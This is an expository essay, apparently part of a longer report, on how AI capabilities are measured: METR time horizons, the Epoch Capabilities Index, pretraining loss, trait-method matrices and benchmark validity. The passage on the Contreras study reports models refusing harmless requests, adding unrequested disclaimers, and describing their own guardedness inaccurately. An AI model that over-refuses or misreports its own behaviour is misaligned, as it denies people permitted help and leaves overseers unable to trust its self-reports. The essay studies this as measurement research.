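METR (2026) reported in June that 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. Drawing on other evidence, including information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

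METR extended the suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

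This allows one more rough check of the conversion rule. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model an ECI of 166, which the rule converts to 21 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the rule's estimate is again too low by nearly one doubling, or 4.7 ECI points. The rule's estimates are too low in all three checks, which suggests that horizons have grown faster relative to the ECI than they did when Epoch AI fitted the relationship. METR has also changed its tasks since then, and it estimated the human times for some of the longest ones without having anyone complete them, so the new horizons may not be fully comparable with the old ones.

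In Lee's figures, the ranking of models also depends on which index is used. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the ECI that emphasises mathematics and 164 on one for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra on the general index, at 164, but higher on the software index, at 167. Since METR mostly tests software work, the software index should predict time horizons better, and it would put Fable 5.1 ahead.

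Neither scale covers work that a computer cannot easily mark. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had improved from clearly below the required standard to borderline. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. Both scales can therefore overstate how useful these models are, even when their results agree.

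### Pretraining loss as a third scale

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for a different kind of measure, pretraining loss. This is the error a language model makes in predicting text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses and proposed that laboratories use such figures to limit how fast they advance. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but arguing that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

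His main evidence is a comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the values in the charts. A lower loss is better. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
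| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which has a clearly lower loss. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss and the ECI differ here because developers apply reinforcement learning after the point at which they measure loss. This known cause makes the discrepancy much easier to interpret than the one between the ECI and METR time horizons for Gemini 3 Pro.

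Loss and the index can nevertheless look almost interchangeable over a shorter period. The charts give both figures for seven Anthropic models from between June and November 2026, from Fable 5 (a loss of 0.250 and an index of 169.9) to an unreleased model (0.225 and 186.3). The correlation across these seven is −0.95, which could suggest that loss and the index measure the same thing, but the earlier models show that they can move separately. The correlation between the ECI and METR's horizons could mislead in the same way, because it also comes from a period when nearly everything improved together.

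Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reports that METR saw no comparable acceleration in the ECI. This may be partly because OpenAI measured its loss on a sample of its own code, a narrow kind of text. But even with a perfectly representative sample, nobody knows how large a fall in loss should correspond to one point on the ECI.

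Kaplan also considers what would happen if the measures became limits. According to 机器之心, he argues that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing the final stage of pretraining, because customers never use the model in that form. To lower its ECI, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index like the ECI, targeted tests, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies.

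The index would also need those evaluators. Anthropic's version scores Fable 5.1 at 174.6 and Epoch AI's scores it at 164, although both use the same method and aim to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. Under the launch rule, that difference would multiply a time horizon by more than four. Most of the benchmarks Anthropic adds are internal, so outsiders cannot work out where the extra ten points come from. The charts also compare Claude models in Anthropic's best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public one, which makes Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, 179.4 to 176.4, hard to interpret.

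## Measuring one trait by several methods

METR's time horizons and the ECI differ in both what they measure and how they measure it, so when they rank two models differently, either difference could be the cause. Psychologists separate the effects of trait and method by measuring several traits with each of several methods. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed arranging the correlations between these measurements in a table that shows whether scores depend more on the trait or on the method.

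### Two traits and two methods

Suppose researchers want to measure caution and persistence in a large group of language models. They give each model a questionnaire about itself and have people rate how it behaves. The correlations below are invented.

| | Caution, questionnaire | Persistence, questionnaire | Caution, rated | Persistence, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | (0.74) | | | |
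| Persistence, questionnaire | 0.59 | (0.74) | | |
| Caution, rated | 0.25 | 0.10 | (0.74) | |
| Persistence, rated | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | (0.74) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, or how well each measure agrees with itself. They should be the highest in the table, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the matrix to evaluate ergonomic assessments, lists further criteria. Two measures of one trait by different methods should agree more than measures of different traits by different methods, and here they do (0.25 against 0.10). They should also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method, but here they agree much less (0.25 against 0.59).

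A simple model shows how much of each score comes from the method. Assume that traits and methods act independently and that the two methods have no errors in common. Let T be the share of a score's variance due to the trait, M the share due to the method, and φ the correlation between caution and persistence. Then

same trait, different methods: T = 0.25,

different traits, different methods: T × φ = 0.10,

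different traits, same method: T × φ + M = 0.59.

The solution is φ = 0.4 and M = 0.49, so the method accounts for almost twice as much of the variance in each score as the trait does. The remaining 26% is random error. The reliabilities are consistent with this solution, since a repeated measure should correlate with itself at T + M = 0.74, and it does here.

A researcher who had only the questionnaire might wrongly conclude that caution and persistence are almost a single trait, because their correlation after the usual correction for random error would be 0.59 / 0.74 = 0.80. Repeating the questionnaire would not help much. Even if endless repetition removed all the random error, the trait would account for only 0.25 / 0.74 = 34% of the variance. Averaging one questionnaire score with one behaviour rating raises the trait's share to 40%, because the two method errors partly cancel.

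The calculation still requires the two methods to have independent errors. If a polished, helpful tone influenced both the questionnaire answers and the human raters, T would include the effect of that tone. In the matrix, the similar rankings that Everitt and colleagues found on their four block tasks are closer to a reliability than to agreement between different methods.

### Benchmarks that share a format

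Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families. Nobody designed existing benchmarks to cover every concept in every format, so they do not form a complete matrix. The researchers therefore grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared their rankings of the models.

For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks of different concepts often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same one. This separation is even weaker than the one Epoch AI found between its benchmark categories. Safety benchmarks for a single concept, by contrast, often agreed only weakly. Some of them may be faulty, or their makers may define the concept differently, as Cronbach and Meehl's two psychologists did with "aggressiveness".

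In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design, such as multiple-choice questions or free answers graded by a language model, agreed more than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. The invented table shows the same pattern. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias benchmark, so a model that reasons better may get credit for being less biased.

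These results do not extend to agentic abilities. To save computation, Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that takes more than one exchange with the model.

### Asking a model about itself

A questionnaire is an easy way to measure a language model's tendencies, but earlier researchers found that the answers did not predict behaviour. They had used human personality tests, so the human categories may have been the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about tendencies of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

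Factor analysis of the answers gave five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. A model counts as guarded, for instance, if its answers describe it as refusing ambiguous requests. Answers to the questions for each trait were highly consistent, with reliabilities from 0.93 to 0.97, and the two halves of the 30 runs produced nearly identical factors. The overall fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.65, so Contreras relied on the agreement between the two halves instead.

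To measure behaviour, Contreras ran 20 everyday prompts five times on each of the 25 models, which produced 2,500 responses. In total, 151 people gave 906 ratings of the five traits, covering 300 of the responses. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the responses except those from its own developer's models. The correlations across the models were as follows.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
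|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to the human ratings (average correlation 0.09, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

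Noise in the ratings explains only part of this. The reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, and a reliability of 0.31 limits a measure's correlation with any other measure to about 0.56 (√0.31). But the ratings of guardedness were the most reliable, and they correlated slightly negatively with self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

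Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the maximum the ratings' reliability allows, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. But the models' descriptions hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

Twenty-five models are enough to rule out a moderate average correlation but too few to draw firm conclusions about each trait separately. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Some of the 25 also come from the same families, and the 20 prompts may have given the models too few chances to show some of the traits.

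#### When two automated measures agree

The responsiveness results are a warning about checking one automated measure against another. Self-report correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges, which would look like good convergent validity if nobody had asked people. If all three measures reflected one latent variable with independent errors, the three-test formula from earlier would give the judges a squared loading of

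0.53 × 0.59 / 0.18 = 1.74,

which is impossible because it exceeds 1. An error shared by the judges and the questionnaire would explain this. Both come from language models, which may have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant is like. Contreras ran an equivalent check and could not rule out chance with only 25 models. But controlling for the length and formatting of the responses did not weaken the link between self-report and the judges, so those features do not explain it.

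The wording of the questions also affected the results. Some questions asked directly whether the model tends to do something, while others described a situation and offered four courses of action. When both kinds targeted the same tendencies, the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. The high reliabilities therefore apply to one way of asking.

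One known source of such errors is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that language models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. Pairs of opposite statements can separate this tendency from the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to both statements has a trait score of (4 − 4) / 2 = 0 and a response bias of (4 + 4) / 2 − 3 = 1. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies a similar separation to 56 language models and 20,993 people who took the same 300-item personality test. The people differed mainly in the traits, while the language models differed mainly in response bias. In Contreras's questionnaire, the gaps between ordinary and reversed questions were small,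 but two scales kept few reversed questions.

#### What this means for agency and ability

Contreras's study is only indirect evidence about whether models can accurately report their own goals or capability, because Contreras did not ask them about either. Self-reports of agency are probably unreliable. The models could not accurately report how cautious they were, even though observers could see it in their responses, and having goals is harder to observe than caution. Developers also have an interest in how a model answers when users ask about its goals. A researcher who wants to know whether a model pursues a goal should give more weight than self-reports to the model's choices in varied situations, or to a comparison of its behaviour with its activations, like the one in the maze experiments of Arghal and colleagues.

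Claims about ability are easier to check. To test a model's claim that it can solve a kind of problem, researchers can give it twenty such problems and count the correct answers. They need to test each kind of ability separately, since the results for verbosity and guardedness were so different.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a language model?

Comparing people with language models on one test requires measurement invariance, which means that the chance of a given answer depends on the test-taker's level of the construct and not on whether they are a person or a model. In a factor model, this requires that the same indicators depend on the same latent variables in both groups, that the loadings are equal, and that people and language models with equal values on the latent variables have equal expected scores.

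Personality tests fail the first two conditions. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the latent structure of two questionnaires in people and in three language models. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar constructs in the models, and that the constructs may not exist there. The item whose loading fell from 0.60 in people to 0.25 in GPT-4 is an example of unequal loadings. Sühr and colleagues explain that test-makers calibrate loadings on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, which does not include language models.

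Ability tests might do better, since their questions have right answers. A person of ability 0 answers the earlier question, with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, correctly 12% of the time. If its difficulty for language models were −1, a model of the same ability would answer correctly 88% of the time. But if every question were easier for models by the same amount, researchers could not tell this apart from higher ability. They can detect only questions that are unusually easy or hard for models compared with the rest of the test.

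Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for such questions in two tests. One was a chemistry test with 22 questions, which 931 school students took. The other was the mathematical part of a university entrance exam, with 40 questions and more than 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times. For each question, the researchers fitted

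log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG,

where R is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, and G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person. If β₂ and β₃ are both 0, people and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test are equally likely to get the question right.

This method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. A second method, which compares people and chatbots within bands of similar scores, flagged 17 and 29 respectively. The chemistry averages were close, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but they hid large differences.

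| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' success rates is about −0.07, so how hard a question was for students barely predicts how hard it was for the chatbots. With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4.

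The exact number of flagged questions is uncertain for two reasons. The 120 chatbot responses come from only six chatbots, so they are not independent. The method also matches people and chatbots by their scores on the other questions, which is fair only if most of those questions work the same way for both groups. If nearly half the chemistry questions do not, the method may flag some questions wrongly and miss others that it should flag.

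*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) compared the success rates of people and models on a much larger set of questions, 828 from the January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three versions of Claude 4.5, each with two prompts. The success rates of people and models on each question correlated at 0.40 (interval 0.34 to 0.45). A simulation in which models differ from people only by being better overall gave a correlation of 0.63 (interval 0.59 to 0.66). The models therefore seem to differ from the candidates in the kind of ability they have as well as in its level.

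Images may account for part of this, since the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high for questions with an image as for others, even when the models received the image. The exams may therefore test how well models read images as well as what they know about medicine, and models could be weaker at one than the other. The models were also strong enough that all 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, which leaves only 160 questions on which their results could differ.

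A high exam score still shows that a model can answer the exam's questions, but inferring other abilities from the score requires invariance. Passing a medical exam is evidence that a person has skills the exam doesn't test directly, because people who can pass it tend to have those skills too. Making the same inference about a model requires evidence from models.

### A proposed matrix for language models

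In May 2026, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues proposed a trait-method matrix for evaluating language models (*Coordinates of Capability*). They convert each response into a point in a mathematical space where responses with similar meanings lie close together. A model is unstable if its responses to different wordings of the same question lie far apart. Distance from a reference point measures the model's position, and the area its responses cover measures how many viewpoints it expresses.

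Five of the proposal's nine measures concern instability under changes such as paraphrasing, translation and longer conversations. Two concern position, one coverage, and one the stability of AI judges. Each observed distance is the sum of a trait effect, a method effect and random error. If translating a question changes a model's answers a lot but paraphrasing it hardly changes them, Sakhawat and colleagues attribute the instability to translation rather than to the model in general. This is a sensible diagnosis that researchers could apply now.

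But the proposed table never measures two traits by the same method, because each way of changing the prompt belongs to a single trait. Campbell and Fiske's matrix is useful because it includes such measurements. Without them, researchers cannot make the comparison that exposed the problem in the invented example (0.25 against 0.59). "Trait" also means something different here. Campbell and Fiske would treat a change in scores caused by rewording as a method effect, whereas here it is the evidence for a trait called instability.

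The stated contributions are a survey of earlier work, a set of formulas and a classification. They do not include an experiment that fills the matrix with models' scores. Sakhawat and colleagues describe the three main dimensions as orthogonal, meaning unrelated, but this would need testing. They cite a finding that models which cover more viewpoints tend to be less politically neutral, which suggests that coverage and position may be related.

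The method requires that a small change in a text's meaning move its point only slightly. The proposal explicitly excludes logic, arithmetic and computer code, because changing a single character there can change everything. It may therefore help with measuring opinions and consistency, but it does not cover the mathematics and coding tasks on which capability indices depend.

### How often researchers check

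Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark makers support their claims. From 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
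| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The criteria behind the first two figures were lenient. Almost half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. A benchmark could count as having evidence of construct validity even if its makers only suggested that their design captured what users want. Some of the answers also involved judgement. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

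The comparison with similar benchmarks is the closest of these to a test of convergent validity, and about a third of the papers included one. Testing discriminant validity also requires benchmarks of different traits, and a trait-method matrix requires measuring each trait in several formats. Desai and colleagues write that "few, if any" benchmarks have been validated in this sense.
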